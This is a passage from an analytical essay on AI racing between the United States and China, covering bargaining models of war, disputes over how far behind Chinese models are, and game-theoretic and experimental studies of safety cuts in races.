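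Fearon and Jin drop that assumption. Rebels who accept a modest offer reveal that they are weak, and the government may then prefer to go back to war. So rebels refuse such offers, and neither side makes serious offers until the fighting has revealed a lot. Fearon and Jin think this fits history better than steady haggling, since states often leave their war aims unchanged for long periods and then suddenly start to negotiate. Langlois and Langlois (2011), in *Does the Principle of Convergence Really Hold?*, similarly find that rivals who can choose when to make offers keep making extreme demands until they have fought much of the war.

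The government learns faster from the fighting when weak and strong rebels would fare more differently. Suppose it could never crush strong rebels but would have a 20% chance each year of crushing weak ones. If it starts out 80% sure that they are weak, it has to fail for seven years before it thinks they are more likely to be strong than weak. If weak rebels were just as likely to survive as strong ones, the government would learn nothing from their survival. Similarly, an AI developer that stays in the race for another year shows that it is strong only if a weak one would probably have dropped out, and a weak developer with rich backers might stay in.

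### What the length of wars shows

Some historical evidence supports the theory. In *Logics of War*, a study of wars over the past two centuries, Weisiger argues that leaders who go to war expecting an easy victory usually discover their mistake quickly and with fairly few casualties. Weisiger traces the most destructive wars to a commitment problem, namely mistrust of the other side's intentions.

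*Learning from the Battlefield* (Weisiger, 2016) studies when wars between states end, using the dates of battle deaths. Settlement was more likely after more extensive fighting, and countries were more likely to make concessions when their battlefield results had worsened. Brief surges in violence did not make settlement more likely. New leaders with no political ties to whoever had started the war were more likely to take power when the war was going badly, and more likely to end it. Some governments, especially autocracies, therefore seem to learn partly by replacing the leader who misjudged the war.

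Ramsay (2008), in *Settling It on the Field*, found a pattern that fits the theory less well. If battles steadily correct rivals' beliefs, peace should become more likely as fighting goes on. In Ramsay's data on twentieth-century battles, the chance that a war would end rose over the first 30 or 40 days of battle but then fell for a long time. After 250 to 300 days of battle, a war was less likely to end than it had been at the first battle. The chance rose again only in the longest wars, probably because one side was exhausted. Shock victories had no statistically significant effect.

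Ramsay suggests that the states that settle early were bluffing, which leaves wars between states that would fight even if they knew everything about each other. But the result could also arise if all rivals learn from fighting. Those with small disagreements would settle early, and the wars still going after 40 days would be between rivals that started with larger disagreements. The data also leave out naval battles and many wars that did not involve Western powers or Israel.

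Commitment problems can't be the whole explanation for war either. Fearon points out in *Fighting Rather than Bargaining* that if they were the only cause, a war would end only when one side defeated the other or when some outside change made agreements enforceable. Yet most wars between states end in negotiated settlements.

### A deal after five signals

An example shows how long rivals might take to learn enough for a deal. Suppose A and B are each 80% sure of being the stronger side, and the stronger side is certain to win. Both have square-root utility, the loser gets nothing, and racing has no other downside. From time to time, both see the same piece of news, which is twice as likely to appear when A is stronger as when B is.

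Each signal doubles the odds that both rivals give A of winning. After the first signal, A's odds on itself rise from 4:1 to 8:1, while B's odds on itself fall from 4:1 to 2:1. As before, each rival's minimum share is the square of the chance it gives itself of winning, and a deal is possible only if the two minimum shares total no more than 100%.

| Signals favouring A | A's estimate of its own chance | B's estimate of its own chance | A's minimum share | B's minimum share | Total |
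|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 64% | 64% | 128% |
| 1 | 89% | 67% | 79% | 44% | 123% |
| 2 | 94% | 50% | 89% | 25% | 114% |
| 3 | 97% | 33% | 94% | 11% | 105% |
| 4 | 98.5% | 20% | 96.9% | 4.0% | 100.9% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 11% | 98.5% | 1.2% | 99.7% |

The first signal makes B less confident of winning but A more confident, so it brings them little closer to a deal. A deal becomes possible only after the fifth signal, when B will accept less than 2% of the prize, which is closer to surrendering than to sharing it.

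With linear utility and no costs, a deal never becomes possible, because B always gives itself a better chance of winning than A gives it. After five signals, their estimates of their own chances still add up to 110%. But the disagreement keeps shrinking, so any cost of racing eventually makes a deal possible. If the combined costs are a tenth of the prize, this takes six signals.

Losses from racing matter even more with square-root utility. If racing would destroy a fifth of the prize, A and B could settle after the first signal, with A taking about 64% of the prize and B about 36%. They have learned very little by then, but they have much more to save by stopping.

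In practice, signals of this strength would point to the stronger rival only about two times in three, and opposite signals would cancel out. If racing had no cost, a deal would become possible only when one side was five signals ahead, which would take about 14 signals on average. There would be a 3% chance that the weaker side got five ahead first.

The example assumes that both rivals interpret the news the same way. The students in the lawsuit experiments read the same file but interpreted it differently. If each rival accepted good news about itself and explained away bad news, both could become more confident with every piece of news.

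### When openness makes a race safer

Even if rivals learn who is ahead, they may race harder as a result. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each state has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its performance in the race is its capability minus its safety, so choosing more safety lowers its chance of winning.

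The winner deploys the technology, and the level of safety it chose is the probability that deployment goes well. If deployment goes badly, the disaster harms both states equally. Each state values its own successful deployment at 1, a disaster at 0, and its rival's successful deployment somewhere in between. The more hostile the two states are, the lower that middle value is.

A state's chance of winning depends on its lead in performance and on the decisiveness of the race, m:

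chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead))

A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, but 88% if m is 10. In a decisive race, where m is high, a small cut in safety can therefore greatly increase a state's chance of winning, which tempts both states to cut more.

Emery-Xu and colleagues see this in the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the Americans could forecast how long the remaining work would take. They later went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller feared it might ignite the atmosphere, which the project's scientists had calculated was improbable.

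The model compares states that know neither side's capability, only their own, or both. States that know neither are always at least as safe as states that know only their own, because a state that can't tell whether it is strong or weak doesn't know whether cutting safety would help it.

Revealing both sides' capabilities can make the race safer or more dangerous. If the states discover that they are far apart, the laggard has little hope of catching up by cutting safety, so the leader can be careful. If they discover that they are close, each has a strong reason to cut safety to get ahead. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, with hostility at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, a leader that is 0.9 ahead in capability chooses full safety. A leader that is 0.45 ahead chooses 50% safety, and one that is 0.09 ahead chooses 10%.

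Averaged over all possible gaps, openness is safer than secrecy unless the race is highly decisive. In one simulation, openness became more dangerous once m, the measure of decisiveness, passed about 6. At that value, a lead of 0.2 gives a 77% chance of winning.

The model suggests another way for overprecision to cause harm, although its states are not overconfident and can't make agreements. A government that is too sure how research will turn out will overestimate how decisive the race is, and will give up safety for a smaller advantage than it expects. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could add needless risk.

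In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States built up its own. In 1961, the Americans learned that they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had only 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented this race by credibly revealing its real strength. That is doubtful, because the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, despite knowing that it had been ahead. The race also began with Americans overrating their rival rather than themselves.

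The Americans made the opposite mistake about satellites: President Eisenhower underestimated Soviet progress and gave the American programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States then sped up its work and launched a satellite within four months. Correcting the American government's overconfidence made it race harder. When a government has no offer of a guaranteed share, learning that a rival is close or ahead gives it a reason to hurry.

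### Whether AI developers will learn in time

AI developers give each other frequent public signals of their strength by releasing models that rivals can test, but they may still not learn fast enough to reach a deal before one side wins. In the example with A and B, suppose that before each signal there is a 10% chance that one side gains a decisive lead and the race ends. If racing has no other downside, there is only about a 31% chance that the signals make a deal possible before the race ends.

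Releases are also easier to manipulate than battles. A company chooses which models to release, when to release them and which test results to advertise, and it may keep its strongest system private. METR needed internal data to discover how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated. Rivals who see only released models could agree on how capable those models are and still disagree about who is ahead.

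The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows how hard it is to tell whether anyone has changed their mind. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports that the model, from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, rivalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on important benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. The release shook financial markets. President Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of sanctions over alleged theft of intellectual property. The US government still considered it critical to keep its lead in the most advanced AI.

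Investors evidently revised some of their expectations, though share prices reflect expected profits as well as who is expected to win. The officials' threats show that they took the release seriously, but they might have made them either because they had become less sure that America would win or because they still expected it to win and wanted to protect its lead. Neither reaction was a move towards sharing, and both fit the model's prediction that close rivals compete harder.

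Rivals could also draw opposite conclusions from the same release. Anthropic and OpenAI have accused Chinese laboratories of training their systems on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation. An American official who believes distillation explains Kimi K3's success might conclude that Moonshot is good at copying but could not take the lead. Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center think tank, told DW that much of the model's success came from talent, infrastructure and resources. But she also compared distillation to teaching students to pass tests without fully understanding the subject.

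If one side dismisses a signal that encourages the other, the disagreement grows. Suppose that in the example, a release doubles B's estimate of its own odds of winning, while A ignores it. The minimum shares they would accept then add up to 143% of the prize instead of 128%.

Spending can also work against learning. American developers have already spent hundreds of billions of dollars, according to DW, but only the costs still to come give them a reason to settle, as in the lawsuit experiments. In the example, A and B can make a deal after one signal only if racing would still destroy at least 19% of the prize, a threshold that falls to 5% after three signals. If they spend money faster than they resolve their disagreement, they may never reach a point where a deal is possible.

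Much of the risk of catastrophe may come near the end of a race, when developers deploy their most powerful systems. Avoiding it could therefore remain a reason to settle long after they have spent most of the money, but only if they believe the risk is real.

An AI race may also lack the limited defeats from which leaders in a war learn that they are weaker than they thought. A state that loses a battle can lower its expectations and still have an army to bargain with. A developer might learn that it was behind only when its rival reached a decisive capability, and the rival would then have little reason to offer it a share.

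Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is most useful early in a race, while progress is still uncertain, and can be harmful in the final stages, when small leads matter more. Rivals who wait for events to show who is stronger may get their clearest evidence late in the race, when it is most likely to make them cut back on safety.

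## Who leads in AI, and why the measures leave room for optimism

Rivals can learn from events which of them is ahead only if they agree on what being ahead means. In AI, it could mean having the best test scores, the most computing power, the cheapest product or the most useful weapons. People tend to overrate themselves most when they can choose the definition of success, so two developers or two governments could each believe they are ahead without getting any fact wrong.

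### Traits that people define to suit themselves

In 1976 and 1977, the College Board asked a million high school students to compare themselves with their peers. Seventy percent rated their leadership ability above average, and only 2% rated it below. *Ambiguity and Self-Evaluation* (Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg, 2012; first published in 1989) cites this survey and argues that vague words make such ratings possible. A student who organises events can take leadership to mean organising, one who speaks well can take it to mean inspiring people, and both can conclude that they lead better than most.

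To test this, the researchers asked people to rate themselves against their peers on traits that ranged from vague to clearly defined, depending on how many kinds of behaviour each could describe. People rated themselves above their peers on vague traits, such as being sophisticated or disciplined, but not on clearer ones, such as being neat or punctual. They rated themselves less favourably when the researchers gave them a specific definition of a trait.

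Vagueness can't be the whole explanation. Athletic ability is easier to measure than leadership, yet 60% of the students in the College Board survey put themselves above the median in it and only 6% put themselves below.

People also seem to choose their definitions partly because they want to succeed. Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995), in *A New Look at Motivated Inference*, told 16 students that they would play a therapist in front of others and another 16 that they would only watch. All of them read about a successful therapist called Beth and rated how much each of six characteristics, such as being the youngest child or having good grades, had helped her. The students who expected to play the therapist gave more weight to the characteristics they shared with Beth than to those they lacked, but the observers didn't. In a second experiment, students who had just failed an intellectual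 test held self-serving theories about what makes a marriage last, while those who had just succeeded did not.

The groups were small and nobody was competing for a prize. But if the finding carries over, the people running AI programmes are more likely than outside analysts to choose a flattering definition of AI leadership, especially after a setback.

Dunning and his co-authors point out that most people can be above average if each defines ability differently. A careful driver and a fast one can both be right that they drive better than most. In a race for one prize, however, events determine which definition counts. If two rivals both expect to win, at least one will find that they chose the wrong definition.

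### How far behind China is

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI evaluator, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the best American models (CAISI, 2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report on the field, puts the gap at only 2.7% on one leaderboard.

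| Comparison | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on the US government's tests | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on tests DeepSeek chose | April 2026 | About 2 months |
| Chinese and American models on a combined index | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Open and closed models on the same index | January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 with a stricter test |
| Stanford's chosen leaderboard | 2026 | 2.7% |

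The difference between eight months and two comes from the choice of tests. By DeepSeek's own results, its model was about as good as American models that had come out two months earlier. CAISI ran nine tests, including some that are not public, and found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. A selection of the results shows how much room there is to choose:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
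|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 96% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 81% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 79% |
| Translating programs between languages (PortBench) | 44% | 78% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% |

The two models are level in mathematics, but the American model is more than twice as good at hacking, so how far ahead someone thinks it is could depend on which skill they care about.

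Easy tests also hide differences in ability. CAISI combines its results by treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

Suppose one model is enough better than another that its odds of success on any task are ten times as high. On a task the weaker model solves half the time, the stronger one succeeds 91% of the time. On a task the weaker model solves 96% of the time, the stronger one succeeds 99.6% of the time. The same difference in ability produces a gap of 41 percentage points on the harder task and less than 4 on the easier one.

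Under this method, a percentage point near the top of the scale counts for more than one in the middle. That is sensible, but the method still assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability. CAISI gives its five subject areas equal weight, whereas a general might want to give more to hacking and a drug company would probably want to give more to science.

A percentage gap in ratings can mean even less. On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800 and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260, so the Chinese model is 37% lower. But only differences between scores matter on this scale. If CAISI added 1,000 points to every model's score, no prediction would change, but the percentage gap would shrink to 20%. Readers can't judge whether a figure such as 2.7% on this kind of leaderboard is large without knowing how much difference in performance a point represents.

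### Counting the months

Epoch AI measures the gap between Chinese and American models with an index that combines many tests. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model so far and counts back to the last day when the best American model was no better. The gap grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, and then it drops. The longest gap, 14 months, ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. An analyst who wanted a larger or smaller gap could get one by choosing the day before or after such a release.

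The measured gap also depends on Epoch's rule that scores within one point of each other count as equal. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3, 1.5 points below OpenAI's o3, an American model from April 2025. Under that rule, China was about eight months behind as of mid-December 2025. With a two-point margin, the gap would have been about five months. The uncertainty range for Qwen3-Max, 139.8 to 153.2, is much wider than either margin and includes the score of GPT-5, a later and better model than o3.

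A separate Epoch AI analysis accounts for this uncertainty more directly. It compares closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That comparison overlaps heavily with the one between America and China, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up with an earlier leader if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. By that lenient standard, open models were four months behind on average between January and May 2026. The gap would have been six months if Epoch had required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the earlier leader's.

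The same data could support a figure above eight months. The average gap in scores was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Progress comes in jumps, so the number of months depends on which releases one compares.

A lag in months also shrinks if the leader speeds up and the follower keeps pace. Suppose a Chinese developer stays eight points behind while American progress doubles in speed, as METR estimated Anthropic's had by October 2026. The Chinese developer would then be half as many months behind but would still need the same improvement to catch up. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and Epoch's figures are from before June 2026, so someone using them in December to judge who will win would also have to guess how much each side has accelerated since.

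### Kimi K3

How strong Moonshot's Kimi K3 looks depends on the measure. DW described the model as a rival to Claude Fable 5, but a week after its release, British and American government evaluators published a much less flattering result in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

One test gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome and asked them to build working attacks. The strongest models managed to run arbitrary code in an average of 20 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model at hacking.

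These results don't contradict the reports about other benchmarks, because the evaluators tested only hacking. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is less certain than their estimates for other models. It comes from the browser test alone, because the way they had to host the model limited which tests they could run.

Even the hacking results allow more than one reading. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best models. An American official could see this as a comfortable lead. A company defending its network might care more that the model succeeded at all. If its true success rate is one in ten, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. (The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder.)

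The evaluators also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most they could do. The public versions have safeguards against such misuse, while Kimi K3's did not stop it from attempting attacks. Kimi K3 may therefore be more useful to a criminal who can't get round the American safeguards, even though it is the weaker model. Those safeguards hardly matter to a government that owns the stronger model.

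### What the tests leave out

Public tests leave out unreleased models. Epoch AI warns that leading closed laboratories don't always release their best models, for safety or business reasons, so its figures may understate their lead. It also reports evidence that open models do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve public scores. Without public evidence, each side can make hopeful guesses about its own unreleased work, although it knows more about that work than its rival does and can better account for it.

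The United States leads China by a much wider margin in computing power than in test scores. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and that OpenAI's advantage was even larger. Chinese developers can make up part of the difference by copying methods and by distillation. Epoch guesses that this shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold but doesn't close it.

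Computing power is more useful for predicting who will lead than for measuring who leads now. Epoch thinks the gap in capabilities is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because export controls limit China's supply of chips and China's own chip industry is behind. Epoch is much less sure about the longer run. American companies might also pull further ahead by using their best models to speed up research, even if the gap in computing power stays the same. A Chinese optimist could answer that a new method might suddenly make computing power matter less, which Epoch does not rule out.

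Usage is another way to measure who leads, and the results are mixed. CAISI (2025) found that people had downloaded Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, only a tenth as often in its first month as DeepSeek R1, and less than a twentieth as often as OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss. By April 2026, however, several of the most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies, were Chinese. Epoch AI cautions that this ranking is misleading, since most people who use Claude, for example, probably don't reach it through OpenRouter. Chinese developers may also be aiming for cheap models rather than the most capable ones, and they could be winning that race. On five of seven tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than the American model CAISI chose for comparison.

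Military strength is even harder to judge from these measures. A test score can't show how quickly an army will adopt a model or whether the resulting weapons will work, and governments have good reason to hide what they know about both.

### Whether rivals choose the flattering measure

DeepSeek's choice of tests is the clearest example of a developer using a measure that suits it. The table in its technical report is weak evidence that its leaders overrate their chances, because a company selling a product has a reason to advertise its best results whatever it believes. Even on the tests it chose, DeepSeek looked roughly level with American models that were already two months old.

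CAISI is part of the American government, so it has interests too. It chose its tests before seeing the results, so it couldn't drop the ones on which China did well. It also repeated one of DeepSeek's own tests, GPQA-Diamond, and got the same result. Some reason for suspicion remains, because an evaluator might guess in advance which subjects will favour its own side. Two of the tests with the largest gaps also used tasks that are not public. Secrecy stops developers from training on the tasks, but it gives a sceptical Chinese official little chance to check the result.

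Some people pick the measure that makes their own side look worse. Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening". Tang may have been candid, or may have hoped to win more support for Chinese chips and data centres. Americans who want more money for AI or tighter export controls likewise have a reason to stress how close China is. Alarm can also drive a race, and the next section compares it with confidence.

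The same person might use both kinds of measure, telling investors that the company leads and telling a government that the country is about to fall behind. Public statements therefore can't show which measure people believe. Researchers could get better evidence by privately asking officials to name the tests that matter, then showing them the results and seeing whether their choices change. The therapist experiment suggests that officials with a personal stake would change their choices more than outsiders would.

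### Why unclear measures may not produce caution

Drexler argues that uncertainty about the race should make every actor cautious. We can test how far this holds using the disagreement about DeepSeek's position. Suppose an American official believes that the United States is eight months ahead, and a Chinese official believes that China is two months behind. Both expect luck to lengthen or shorten the American lead before either side reaches a decisive capability, and both describe that luck with a bell curve whose width, the standard deviation, represents their uncertainty. As before, both sides have square-root utility, the loser gets nothing, and racing has no other downside.

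| Standard deviation | American estimate of winning | Chinese estimate of winning | Total of minimum shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 63% | 47% | 62% |
| 12 months | 75% | 43% | 75% |
| 6 months | 91% | 37% | 96% |
| 3 months | 99.6% | 25% | 106% |

With a standard deviation of 24 months, both officials would accept an equal split, as Drexler would hope. At 12 months, the American would want at least 56% of the prize, but the Chinese official would accept as little as 19%, so they could still make a deal. A deal becomes impossible only when both are very sure how the race will develop.

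Benchmarks alone therefore don't seem to create enough disagreement to stop two cautious rivals from settling. China is behind on both the tests that favor it and those that don't, and the officials disagree only about how far. If the American official put the US chance of winning at 75%, the Chinese official would have to put China's at more than 66% to rule out a deal. With a standard deviation of 12 months, that means believing China is about five months ahead. A Chinese official could reach that belief by deciding that low prices or wide use matter more than test scores, but not from the overall test results described here.

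The calculation also depends on each official admitting how uncertain the race is, and a precise measurement can make them less likely to do so. CAISI gives DeepSeek V4 Pro's score of 800 a margin of error of 28 points, which is small next to the 460 points separating it from GPT-5.5. That margin covers only statistical error in estimating the score, not the chance that the tests measure the wrong abilities, that a laboratory has a better model in reserve, or that the leader in April will not be the leader when it matters. An official who treats the 28 points as all of the uncertainty will behave like someone in the bottom row of the table.

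## Whether AI racing comes from confidence in winning or fear of losing

An official who thinks China is about to overtake the United States may want to speed up without being sure that America would win. Fear of losing and confidence in winning can both cause racing, but they need different remedies. More accurate estimates of its chances might persuade an overconfident government to settle, while a frightened one would need an agreement it could trust.

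### What each motive predicts

An overconfident actor may refuse a share that it could safely have. An actor that fears defeat finds a reliable share more attractive, so it should race only if nobody offers it one or if a commitment problem makes it doubt that its rival would keep the agreement.

| Situation | An actor racing out of confidence | An actor racing out of fear |
|---|---|---|
| Its rival makes a clear gain | Becomes less sure of winning and more willing to settle | Speeds up |
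| It can sign verified limits that nobody can break | Refuses | Signs |
| It knows it is behind | Loses its reason to refuse a share | Gambles on faster, riskier methods |
| It is far ahead | Keeps racing for the whole prize | Can afford to be careful |

Some of these differences are hard to observe. The United States sped up after Sputnik shook its confidence, but no one had offered it a share that it could accept instead of racing. A laggard may also gamble simply because a risky method gives it the best odds. An offer of unbreakable limits would distinguish confidence from fear most clearly, but neither the United States nor China has had to respond to one.

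### Safe and unsafe moves

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of people recruited online acted as companies racing for technological supremacy. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. They played at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

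Players also earned a little in each round. If both chose Safe, each got 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each got 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 units and the Safe player got 0.6.

Unsafe moves exposed the winner, but not the losers, to the risk of a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The risk was the share of the winner's moves that had been Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk.

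Players didn't need to be overconfident to find Unsafe tempting. If both players always chose Safe, each would earn 59 units on average, and if both always chose Unsafe under the 90% maximum, each would average only about 7. But a player whose rival always chose Safe could average about 99 units in a nine-round race by choosing Unsafe once, which would win the whole prize at a 10% risk of a setback.

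The researchers had registered their main predictions in advance. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected the choice to depend on people's taste for risk, which they measured by having each player pick one of six gambles. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time under both maximums, and those who had picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

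The finding about taste for risk is relevant to the case for a guaranteed share because it suggests that risk-averse players raced as readily as everyone else. But only £2 was at stake, so risk-averse players had little reason to behave differently.

The researchers added the version with a 10% maximum later, and its players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This difference was significant in a simple comparison but not in the main regressions, which controlled for players' backgrounds. The groups also differed in where players came from, with 69% from South Africa in the 10% version, compared with 23% in the 60% version and 43% in the 90% version.

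### Whether falling behind made players reckless

After these null results, the researchers looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 players. The strongest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe when their rival had just done so. Their odds of choosing it were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 45% chance to 66%. The effect was smaller and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057) in the type of analysis the researchers had registered beforehand.

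The evidence that falling behind causes unsafe play is more fragile. In the simplest analysis that included race position, players who were further ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but not significantly. In a more detailed analysis, where the effect of position could vary with both players' last moves, players who were further behind chose Unsafe more often when both had just chosen Safe. That result is significant if the analysis includes the player's first move of the game (p = 0.048) but not if it leaves that move out (p = 0.113).

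Adding up the coefficients from the version that includes the first move gives the effect of being one step further ahead in each case:

| Moves in the last round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | 26% lower |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 8% lower |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 19% higher |
| Both Unsafe | 23% higher |

Players chose Unsafe more often than Safe, so cases where leaders were the more reckless players are at least as common as the others. The coefficients alone don't show whether the effects below the first row differ reliably from zero.

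These data don't rule out a fear of falling behind. People who like Unsafe moves tend to get ahead, so leaders would look reckless even if each person took more risks when behind. The researchers also caution that each move depends on everything that happened earlier in the game, so these patterns don't establish causes.

In a survey after the game, players reported whether they had expected their rival to choose Safe or Unsafe, but nobody asked them how likely they thought they were to win. A player who responded to a rival's Unsafe move by also choosing Unsafe might have feared losing or wanted to retaliate.

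The game also left little room for overconfidence. Progress depended on the players' choices, not their skill, so they had no skill to overrate, and they couldn't take a guaranteed share instead of racing. The experiment shows that people will take risks in a race even when they have little reason to think they are better than their rivals, but it can't measure how much overconfidence matters in a race that depends on skill.

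The researchers also built a model of a population in which people copy strategies that earn more. It roughly reproduced how often each group chose Unsafe, but the best fit required a lot of randomness. At those settings, someone comparing their strategy with one that earned 50 units more would copy it only 62% of the time. The fit is therefore weak evidence that the players were following the strategies in the model.

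### How accurate beliefs can still lead to disaster

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, the same trade-off that Emery-Xu and colleagues use. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

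A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team would hate to lose.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and one team considers cutting its safety by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting an equally safe rival win, so the cut gains it ε × s × e/μ. But if it was going to win anyway, which it believes has probability p, the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. That costs it ε × p. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

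s = p × μ / e,

up to a maximum of 1.

With two equal teams, each correctly puts its chance of winning at 50%. If μ and the enmity e are both 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race has a 50% chance of ending in disaster. With five teams, the chance is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers the chance of disaster to zero for two teams and 60% for five. Teams that don't mind losing at all have no reason to cut safety.

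Armstrong and colleagues don't consider overconfidence, but their formula suggests that it would make these teams safer. If two teams each put their chance of winning at 70%, and a cut in safety still helps them as much as before, both choose a safety level of 0.7 instead of 0.5, because a team that expects to win also expects to suffer from its own shortcuts. If both put their chance at 30%, they choose 0.3. If AI developers underrate themselves, as people often do on hard tasks, they might be more willing to accept a share but more reckless if they had to race.

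The teams in this model can't decline to race, so overconfidence could still be why rivals refuse an agreement. Fear would then explain how much risk they take once they are racing.

### Laggards who cut corners

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds the option of waiting. Two states advance by chance through three stages of knowledge about a dangerous technology. At any point, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Once a state reaches the third stage, its technology is safe and reliable. Winning is worth 0, a shared disaster is worth −1, and losing is worth −e, which is never as bad as the disaster.

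A simplified example shows why a laggard might not wait. Suppose it is certain to lose if it waits. If it deploys what it has now, it has an 11% chance of causing a disaster, a 39% chance of winning and a 50% chance of achieving nothing and then losing. If winning is worth 0, a disaster −1 and losing −e, then deploying is worth −0.11 − 0.5e and waiting is worth −e, so the laggard deploys if e is above 0.22. It would therefore deploy if losing were 60% as bad as a disaster, even though it knows it will probably fail, but would wait if losing were only 10% as bad.

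Stafford and colleagues compare such a laggard to a runner who is too far behind to win fairly but close enough to win by cheating. Catching up can make the laggard more careful, because it can then get the same performance from a version it understands better. When enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, a close race is safer than one with a clear leader. When enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance of winning, it holds back until it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. A leader may also rush, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

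How much the rivals hate losing is an assumption in both models, so neither is evidence of whether real governments are this afraid. But because actors in the models can behave dangerously even when they know their odds exactly, dangerous behaviour in a race is poor evidence of overconfidence.

### What governments and companies say

American officials express both motives, sometimes in the same document. The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan*, released in July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race", describes a contest for global dominance. In its introduction, three senior officials wrote that the race "is America's to win" and called the plan a "roadmap to victory". Trump's own statement, quoted in Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to 'win AI race'*, was more defensive. He argued that national security required "unquestioned and unchallenged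 global technological dominance" because competitors were racing to exploit AI.

Others have stressed the danger of losing more. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, quote Vice President Vance's worry that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." and Senator Chuck Schumer's warning that a country behind in AI would "fall behind everywhere". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI whose goals don't quite match those of its users. His reasoning resembles that of Stafford and colleagues' laggard, although the United States leads on most measures.

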